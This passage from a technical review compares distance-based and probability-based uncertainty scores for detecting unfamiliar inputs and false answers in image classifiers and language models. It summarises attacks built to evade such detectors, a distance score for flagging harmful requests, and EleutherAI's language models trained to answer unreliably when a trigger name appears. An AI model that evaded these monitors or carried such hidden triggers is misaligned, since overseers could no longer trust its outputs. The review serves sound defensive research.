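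#### What the argument leaves open

The linear classifier's shortfall is irreducible only for flat boundaries in the same layer of the same network. A curved boundary might separate activations that a flat one cannot, and another layer or network might keep the missing information. For example, DINOv2 easily rejected the images from other domains that single-domain classifiers accepted.

Errors in benchmarks can also look like a failure of the scores. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training set. One detector's AUROC rose from 32.6% to 91.1% once the test no longer counted that class as unfamiliar. The paper presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal. It found a similar gap between detectors and a classifier trained on the unfamiliar data, and that fitting the covariance can worsen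 performance.

Nobody can calculate the ratio without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Li and colleagues find that adding an "anything else" class to the classifier works only if the training examples for that class resemble the inputs that arrive later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Every detector therefore has to use a substitute for the ratio, and researchers can only test how well that substitute works for a given purpose.

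If the purpose is to avoid wrong answers, an input's source is only a proxy for whether the network will mislabel it. An ape of a new breed comes from a different source than the training data, but there is no reason to reject it if the classifier labels it correctly. Whether the network is unsure of the label is more relevant, which fits softmax's results in FD-Shifts. Li and colleagues partly agree, writing that many applications need a network that copes with noisy images or images from another hospital rather than one that flags them. Training a network to be unsure about a broad set of foreign images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

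Li and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then gave it sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. Softmax scoring accepted more than 95% of these pairs at the usual threshold, which they count as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model gets the label wrong.

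## Tests with adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network get it wrong. The attacker can also try to manipulate the uncertainty score. The tests described so far did not use adversarial inputs.

Softmax confidence is weak evidence that a prediction is correct when an attacker may have altered the input, because raising the wrong class's logit changes the prediction and also increases that class's softmax probability. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, point out that an attacker can often choose the confidence of the wrong prediction.

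To evade a distance score, an attacker must move the activation close to a class centroid as well as change the label. In the five-point example, suppose an attacker alters a typical member of class B so that the network labels it A. If the attacker targets only the label, the activation might land on R, where softmax confidence is 99.9994% but the nearest centroid is 8 units away, so a distance score would detect it. If the attacker also targets A's centroid, the activation would land on P, where confidence is 98% and the distance is zero. Tests are needed to determine whether a small change to a real image can achieve this.

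Researchers also expected the intermediate layers to help. Papernot and Frosst explain that a small change to an image typically grows as it passes through the network. Activations should therefore still resemble the image's true class in early layers and resemble the wrong class only in later ones. If an attacker makes a network label a 6 as a 5, the image's nearest training examples might be mostly 6s in the first layer and mostly 5s in the last. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, describes several detectors that rely on similar differences in activations.

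### Early results

Papernot and McDaniel (2018) tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method that compares the labels of an input's neighbours across layers. They used images of handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, altered by three standard attacks (FGSM, BIM and CW). The table gives the share of altered images that each method labelled correctly.

| Images | Attack | Ordinary network | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
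|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| Digits | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| Digits | CW | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| House numbers | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| House numbers | CW | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Traffic signs | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | CW | 3.0% | 74.5% |

On unaltered images, both methods were between 90% and 99% accurate. The neighbours gave the right label for most CW images because the early activations of those images were still among those of training examples from the true class. They were much less accurate on BIM images.

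Wrong answers do less harm when they come with a low confidence score. On traffic signs altered by FGSM and BIM, the network gave most of its wrong answers a softmax confidence above 90%, while the neighbour method's credibility was below 50% for most altered images. In the early layers, the altered signs also had neighbours from more classes than unaltered signs did, as the layer-by-layer explanation predicts.

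In the same year, Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector on two networks and three image datasets. They trained the detector's layer weights on a tenth of the test images and their altered versions. The table gives the range of AUROCs for separating altered images from originals, first with weights trained on the attack being tested and then with weights trained only on FGSM.

| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on FGSM only |
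|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6% to 99.9% | 99.6% to 99.9% |
| BIM | 96.9% to 99.8% | 95.4% to 99.5% |
| DeepFool | 77.6% to 95.7% | 72.2% to 93.5% |
| CW | 87.1% to 97.0% | 86.2% to 97.0% |

DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works, was the hardest to detect. Earlier layers often detected its images better than the last layer did. (The paper's introduction describes one CW result, 95.8%, as the share of images detected, but the table of results gives it as an AUROC.)

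The detector worked well on attacks it had not been trained on, whereas an earlier method that combined a density score with softmax confidence did not. On one network, the earlier method's AUROC for BIM was 97% when trained on BIM but 3% when trained on FGSM. With FGSM training, it ranked nearly all the altered images as more normal than the originals.

However, adversarial images are a poor substitute for ordinary unfamiliar images when tuning a detector. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 92% of house-number images when Lee and colleagues tuned it on house numbers, but only 42% when they tuned it on adversarial images made with FGSM.

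*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) compared four activation-based detectors on six attacks. Its own method checks whether the training examples that most influenced a prediction are also the input's nearest neighbours. This method beat Mahalanobis distance on three attacks and roughly matched it on two others. However, the attacks in these comparisons were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector.

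### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already given reason to doubt such tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they examined ten detection methods and found that many failed even against attackers who did not know which method was in use. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images are not intrinsic to them.

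Papernot and McDaniel tested their method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to imitate another class's activations in the first layer. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers. They argue that many of the images that fooled the method had become ambiguous or now showed the wrong digit, so a person might also have misread them.

In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) then developed a stronger attack. Their version of the neighbour classifier was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits. With the same limit on how much each pixel could change, the older attack reduced its accuracy to 88.9% and the new one to 17.4%. With a 50% larger limit, accuracy fell to zero.

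Papernot and Frosst object that accuracy alone is not a sufficient test, because the method is supposed to reject answers with low credibility, and most of the altered digits had low credibility. This is a fair criticism of the accuracy figures, but Sitawarin and Wagner had also tested rejection. Rejecting every answer with a credibility below 10% cut accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2%, and 28% of the altered digits still passed at the smaller limit and 43% at the larger one. The classifier mislabelled every digit at the larger limit, so it would have accepted a wrong answer for 43% of them.

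Sitawarin and Wagner did not try to maximise credibility, so an attacker who did could probably achieve higher values. When they limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the altered digits had an average credibility of 38%, compared with 66% for unaltered ones. They still consider credibility a more robust warning than softmax confidence.

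Lee and colleagues reported no comparable test for their adversarial images. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* later tested Mahalanobis distance against an attacker who targeted the score directly. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100, and the attacker altered 128 unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 to make them score as familiar, changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its full range.

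| Score | AUROC before the attack | AUROC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Comparison with class names in CLIP | 94.7% | below 10% |

Before the attack, Mahalanobis distance scored slightly above the human benchmark of about 96%. After it, Mahalanobis distance ranked the altered images as more familiar than genuine ones in most pairs. The attack also made a familiar picture of a crab look unfamiliar, so an attacker could use it to cause false alarms.

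Relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust to the attack, possibly because it ignores deviations in directions where all classes look alike, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to change the score. But the attack used a fixed number of steps and an arbitrarily chosen step size, so a better-tuned one might have reduced the score's AUROC further. Averaging the scores of several networks also improved robustness.

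Testing against an informed attacker is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them against such attackers. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues reduced the accuracy of four systems with detectors to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the altered images.

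### Average-case and worst-case claims

"This score detects unfamiliar inputs" can mean two different things. Suppose the system rejects an input when its distance score *s* is above a cut-off τ. An average-case claim concerns inputs drawn from some collection:

$$P\big(s(x)>\tau \mid x\text{ unfamiliar}\big)\ge 0.95 .$$

A worst-case claim concerns every small change δ that an attacker could make to an unfamiliar input:

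$$s(x+\delta)>\tau\quad\text{for every unfamiliar }x\text{ and every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon .$$

Repeated attempts can defeat a detector even if its average detection rate is high. If a detector catches 98% of altered images, and each of an attacker's 100 attempts has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. An attacker with a copy of the system can test the images in private and submit only one that works.

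The evidence suggests that distance is a useful measure of uncertainty on average, at least for some networks and some kinds of unfamiliar data. It does not show that either distance or softmax probability is reliable in the worst case, and attacks have made both fail on the networks tested.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tests 16 detectors against attacks that target only the classifier, which should be easier to detect than attacks that also target the detector. It rates only two detectors as partly robust, apparently the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances. Lorenz and colleagues do not think resistance to informed attackers should be the ultimate goal for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Their view seems reasonable for a laboratory that examines its own tissue samples, but not for a filter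 that people have a reason to evade.

#### What a guarantee would require

A certificate is a proof that no change below a given size can alter a result. For Euclidean distance to the nearest centroid, one follows from the upper limit in the bi-Lipschitz constraint. If the network can stretch distances by at most a factor *K*, then changing an input by ε moves its activation by at most *K*ε, and its distance score changes by no more than that. An attacker therefore cannot hide an unfamiliar input if

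$$d(z)>\tau+K\varepsilon .$$

In the five-point example, S has a distance of 9 and the cut-off is 3.5, so the margin is 5.5. Changing every colour value of a 32 × 32 image by 1/255 gives a total change of about 0.22. The eight blocks of a constrained ResNet-18 could stretch this up to 26-fold, to about 5.6, which is just over the margin. The problem is worse for larger images, because the same change per pixel adds up to a larger total. An ordinary network, whose stretching is not constrained in this way, could have a much larger *K*.

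Sitawarin and Wagner cite a theoretical guarantee from Wang and colleagues that a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the robustness of the best possible classifier if it uses enough neighbours, but the number required is too large to be practical.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training includes altered images in the training data to make attacks harder. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) proposes training a network this way and then classifying inputs by their neighbours in its activation space. The reasoning is that a robust network reacts little to small changes, so it is worse at separating similar inputs from different classes, and using neighbours might restore some of the lost accuracy.

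A network that classifies robustly does not necessarily detect outliers robustly. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with two familiar classes and two regions of outliers in a plane, arranged so that a perfect defence against small changes is possible. It concludes that training must include attacks on both the familiar inputs and the outliers. Training only on altered familiar inputs teaches the network to keep their labels stable, but not to keep rejecting altered outliers.

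*RODEO* (2025) shows how much adversarial training can help an outlier detector, although its detector does not use a distance score. Without adversarial training, the detector scored 84.3 out of 100 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0 under attack. With adversarial training, it scored 87.4 and 70.2. On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products, the adversarially trained detector scored only 61.5 without an attack and 14.9 with one. A stronger attack could lower the scores under attack.

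*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a detection method that searches for the small change to each input that lowers the confidence score most, then uses that lowest score. Familiar inputs lose less confidence than unfamiliar ones on average, and the paper suggests this is especially true in an adversarially trained network. Because this is a difference between averages, some unfamiliar inputs may still keep a high score.

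Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should reject an altered image of a familiar class or label it correctly. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating such images as unfamiliar. An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the ideal system would label it as one. In many of the results from 2018, rejection counts as success.

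### Images that only the network can recognise

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) found that distance detected adversarial images far better than softmax confidence when the attacker ignored the detector. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with cut-offs meant to flag 5% of unaltered images, Mahalanobis distance flagged 98% of ordinary adversarial images and softmax confidence flagged none. On genuine images of house numbers, distance flagged 70% and softmax confidence flagged 53%.

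Borji's main experiment reverses the usual attack by changing images heavily while keeping the network's original, correct label. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The network labelled all of them correctly with nearly 100% confidence. Its calibration error was therefore about zero, but only because the experiment excluded images that had lost the correct label.

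Softmax confidence and the energy score flagged none of these adversarial images, while Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. When the attacker also aimed for a small Mahalanobis distance, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, and at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded. The attacker changed the images as much as before.

The attack also evaded a detector fitted to different data, so an attacker does not need the detector's exact centroids and covariance. However, both detectors used the same network, so the test does not show that the attack would work without access to that network. Adversarial training did not help. Randomised smoothing, which can certify a classifier's label against small changes, also failed to stop the original attack, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary images so much that the result is hard to interpret.

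Even against an attacker who ignored the detector, the advantage of distance depended on the network and the score. In a small vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance flagged only 43% to 50% of the heavily altered images. A nearest-neighbour score that compares activation directions flagged none on the ResNet-18. One detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist the informed attacker, but its cut-off came from the data used to fit it, and it wrongly flagged 77% of unaltered images.

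## Studies of language models

An image classifier produces one label per input, while a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, the system picks a token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Although the vocabulary is fixed, the set of possible answers is not, so a written answer has no class centroid.

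### Token probability and perplexity

The counterpart of softmax confidence is the probability of the tokens in the answer. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a prompt *x*, researchers use either the product of the token probabilities, called sequence probability, or perplexity, which adjusts for length:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),\qquad \text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\right).$$

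A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a sequence probability of 36% and a perplexity of 1.41. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.9 for every token has a sequence probability of 12% and a perplexity of 1.11. Lower perplexity means higher confidence, so the first answer is more certain by sequence probability, but the second is more certain by perplexity.

Both measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model asked for the capital of Australia might divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". The first token then has a low probability even though both answers are right.

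Averaging over tokens can also hide a single improbable token, which might be an invented name or date. Five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have the same perplexity, 1.25, as four near-certain tokens and one with a probability of 0.33. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, found that the distribution of entropy over an answer's tokens helps detect false statements, beyond what the average shows.

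### Reference sets instead of classes

A language model produces an activation for every token at every layer, so a 32-layer model produces 1,600 activations for a 50-token answer. A distance score requires choosing which tokens and layers to use and what to measure the distance from.

Researchers can rarely measure distance from a general-purpose model's training data, because the data are enormous and usually unpublished. They instead collect a reference set of prompts or answers, and calculate one mean and one covariance matrix from the model's activations on that set. *LPDS* (2026), for example, measures how far a variation of a maths problem lies from up to 200 variations that the model answered correctly.

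The meaning of a large distance depends on the reference set. An activation far from those produced by news articles suggests an unfamiliar kind of document, while one far from those produced by correct answers may indicate a mistake.

A boundary score requires at least two groups. A text classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has these groups, with the same kinds of centroids and boundaries as an image classifier. For written answers, researchers can label sample answers as true or false and train a simple classifier on their activations. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes this approach, called linear probing, which can use the last token's activation or an average over all tokens. The resulting boundary separates true answers from false ones, whereas the boundaries in the softmax layer separate one token from another.

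### Unfamiliar documents in summarisation and translation

The best early evidence for distance came from models trained for a single task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) used one model that summarised BBC news articles and another that translated English into French. They averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens and measured the distance from this average to the training examples. To get a relative distance, they subtracted the distance to a broad collection of web text.

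The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing unfamiliar texts from familiar ones, with distances calculated from the models' outputs.

| Task | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Summarisation | Articles from 38 publishers | 66.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Summarisation | Reddit stories | 90.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
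| Translation | Medical text | 36.3% | 78.4% | 84.5% |
| Translation | IT text | 34.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% |
| Translation | Legal text | 39.2% | 48.2% | 35.5% |

Perplexity was worse than guessing in four of these six tests, so the models were usually more confident on the unfamiliar texts. For CNN articles, the summariser often wrote "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this may have low perplexity even when it is unrelated to the article.

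Every score failed to reject the legal text. Accepting it was arguably correct, however, because the model translated it well and about 49% of its distinct words also occurred in the training data, the largest share of any test set.

Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate the activations of the training examples from those of the web text. Its logit, a boundary score, detected CNN articles with an AUROC of 98.9%. They show that relative Mahalanobis distance reduces to such a classifier under conditions that include a shared covariance matrix, because the quadratic terms then cancel, as they do for two image classes. The classifier's scores for news from other publishers overlapped heavily with those for dialogue, while the relative distance put the news between the BBC articles and the dialogue.

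#### Predicting the quality of the output

Detecting an unfamiliar article does not show whether its summary is bad. Ren and colleagues therefore compared the scores with human ratings of summaries and automatic ratings of translations. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of texts and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.256 means the rankings agree on about 63% of pairs.

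| Score | Summaries, familiar | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar | Translations, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of the two rankings | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

Among the BBC articles, distance barely correlated with summary quality. The correlation rose when the test included other sources, probably because the model summarised them less well. Perplexity had the opposite weakness, with a correlation of only 0.068 on chat conversations. When the texts were mixed, adding the two rankings predicted quality better than either alone. Ren and colleagues compare this combination to Mukhoti and colleagues' use of entropy for ambiguous images and density for unfamiliar ones.

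### Distance as a test for false answers

A wrong answer to a familiar question is harder to detect by distance. For example, a model asked for Australia's capital may produce similar activations for "Sydney" and "Canberra" because both are ordinary answers.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) tested Mahalanobis distances based on activations averaged over an answer. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) cites the benchmark's finding that these distances did much worse than simple baselines. In the later paper's own tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, distances based on averaged activations were usually no better than random at identifying poor answers.

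#### Scoring each token

Averaging tokens' activations before measuring distance can cancel out the deviations that the distance is meant to detect. If one token's activation lies 5 units above the reference mean and another lies 5 units below it, their average equals the mean. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead calculate a distance for each token and average the distances. For the reference set, they use only tokens from answers that met a correctness standard.

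Scoring individual tokens improved the results on ten of the eleven datasets and made little difference on the other. The middle layers usually worked best. Restricting the reference set to good answers also mattered, especially on medical questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

The full method calculates the distances at every layer, compresses them into ten numbers and trains a linear regression on these to predict answer quality. The regression needs graded answers for training, so the result is no longer a pure distance score.

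Vazhentsev and colleagues measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio. They rejected the least certain answers first and tracked the average quality of the rest. The ratio is 0 if this order is no better than a random one and 1 if it removes the worst answers first. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, using relative distances.

| Questions | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Trained token distances | Distances and sequence probability |
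|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Medicine (MedQUAD) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| School maths (GSM8k) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Even with training, the distances alone were worse than sequence probability on trivia, science and common misconceptions, but better on medicine, maths and exams. Adding sequence probability to the regression helped most on the exams, where the combination was far better than either measure alone.

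The method added 5% to 8% to the model's running time, while methods that sample several answers and compare them added at least 315%.

#### Transfer to other kinds of question

The advantage partly disappeared when Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on other datasets. On common misconceptions, the combined score fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below sequence probability's 0.28. On the exams it fell only to 0.68, well above sequence probability. A second way of combining distance with sequence probability held up better and had the best average rank in this test.

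Classifiers trained directly on activations transferred worse. The score of SAPLMA, a small network trained to predict whether an answer is true, fell from 0.48 to −0.10 on the exams, which is worse than random rejection. Evidently, a boundary that separates true from false answers to one kind of question may not separate them for another kind.

### Comparisons from 2026

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three models. Two tasks tested whether short and long answers were factually supported. The third tested whether answers stuck to a supplied document, and the fourth tested whether the model declined to answer questions about things that do not exist.

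Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Sequence probability was a strong baseline, but no score was consistently reliable. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that the activations for a false statement need not be unusual, because the same model produces both true and false statements.

Agnimo and colleagues used the LM-Polygraph implementation, which averages activations over an answer, so their result confirms the weakness of averaging but may not apply to token-level distances. The models they tested, Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2, were also old by 2026. They chose these models because human annotators had already marked the unsupported statements in the models' answers to the document task.

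On that task, the number of tokens in an answer detected unsupported answers from the larger Llama 2 model with an AUROC of 75%, better than any of the uncertainty scores. Longer answers have more opportunities for errors, and the share of answers with an unsupported statement rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, the token count was little better than guessing. Any score that depends on length can therefore appear to detect false statements when it mainly detects long answers.

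*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, sequence probability ranked best among the methods that need only one answer, but two methods that compare several sampled answers ranked higher. None of the 16 methods in that test measured distance from a reference set, so the result shows that token probability remains competitive but not that it beats distance.

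### Rejecting strange or harmful requests

Distance can also be used to assess a request before the model answers it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the AI company Anthropic tested a way to recognise harmful requests without having seen any, by measuring how much a request's activation deviated from those of ordinary requests for help.

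The score was a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. It is a distance computed with correlations minus one computed without them, so it mainly detects unusual combinations of numbers. For two numbers with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the score is −3.8 if both are 2 above their means, but 72 if one is 2 above and the other 2 below.

Anthropic tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger models detected harmful requests better, and the middle layers of the large models worked best. The highest AUROC was about 85%.

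Ten examples of harmful requests raised the AUROC of the largest model to 94%. With the same examples, the 13-million-parameter model, which is roughly 4,000 times smaller, reached 86%, about as good as the largest model without examples.

The distance measures how unusual a request is, not how harmful it is. It could also flag a harmless request on an unusual subject, and it could miss a harmful one phrased like an ordinary request for help. Rejecting everything unusual is more useful for an assistant with a narrow purpose, such as answering only programming questions. This part of the paper did not compare distance with perplexity.

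### Models trained to be unreliable in certain contexts

Something in the prompt may also make a model answer familiar-looking questions unreliably. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) created this problem to test whether they could detect it from the model's activations.

One study trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name like "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer.

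The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers collected activations from the easiest quarter of the questions, using only four of the "Alice" names.
2. They fitted each detector to these activations. In the main tests, the detector received no "Bob" examples.
3. They tested it on the hardest quarter of the questions, with twelve new names of each kind, and measured how well it separated "Bob" prompts from "Alice" prompts.

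The new names prevented a detector from relying on recognising one word. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that ran the project, had reached an average AUROC of 95% in an earlier version with only two names.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Local outlier factor, which compares an activation's density with its neighbours' | 84.6% | 76.2% |
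| Change in the answer after a misleading rephrasing | 50.6% | not reported |
| Quantum entropy, which also uses unlabelled test prompts | 93.6% | 79.1% |

These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table averages over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 86% to 96% | 89% to 97% |
| City populations | 91% | 49% |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 80% | 52% |
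| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74% | 53% |
| Science questions | 52% | 42% |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 49% | 53% |

No detector worked on every task, though some of the failures have simple explanations. Llama had not properly learned the unreliable behaviour on three tasks (hemispheres, science questions and whether one sentence follows from another), so there was little to detect. On the science and population tasks, the correct answer was nearly always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, which made the hard questions look unusual in every context. Neither explanation accounts for why the detectors did little better than guessing for Llama on positive and negative texts, where the model had learned to behave differently.

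Distance also responded to the context more than to mistakes. On Mistral, its AUROC was 83% for questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer and 79% where it gave a wrong one. A system that rejected the flagged answers would therefore have discarded many correct ones.

#### Why Llama was harder

In a later update, EleutherAI attributed much of the difference to the distance between the "Alice" and "Bob" centroids, relative to the overall variance of the activations. The centroids were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. This measure explained the detectors' success well, but calculating it requires labelled "Bob" examples, so researchers cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work.

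The group then tried more flexible descriptions of Llama's activations. A normalising flow transforms activations into a simpler distribution, and a sparse autoencoder describes each one by a small number of learned features. Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results after the flow as on the original activations, and the sparse autoencoder's scores were similar. The average AUROCs were between 73% and 74%. The flow's own density did worse, at 58%, perhaps because training on the new task had shifted the activations.

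If a poor Gaussian fit had been the main problem, at least one of these methods should have helped. The results instead suggest that activations from the two contexts largely overlapped on the difficult tasks. EleutherAI had also tested detectors that estimate how changes inside the network would affect its answer, but these did not consistently beat detectors based on activations alone. The group has since made this work a lower priority.

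### Model size

The direct comparisons of distance with token probability for detecting false answers used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Vazhentsev and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test a 70-billion-parameter model. The largest model tested with a distance score in these studies is Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, but the score was applied only to requests, not to answers. Ou and colleagues used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and, through an online service, the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but they did not test distance on DeepSeek-V3. Such services generally do not provide the activations that a distance score needs.

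The effect of model size on distance-based detection is also unclear. Detection improved with size in Anthropic's tests, which used models from one family. Johnston and colleagues found worse detection in Llama 3.1 8B than in the less capable Mistral 7B, but these models are almost the same size and were trained differently. Johnston and colleagues suggest testing whether training on more text makes unreliable behaviour harder to detect.
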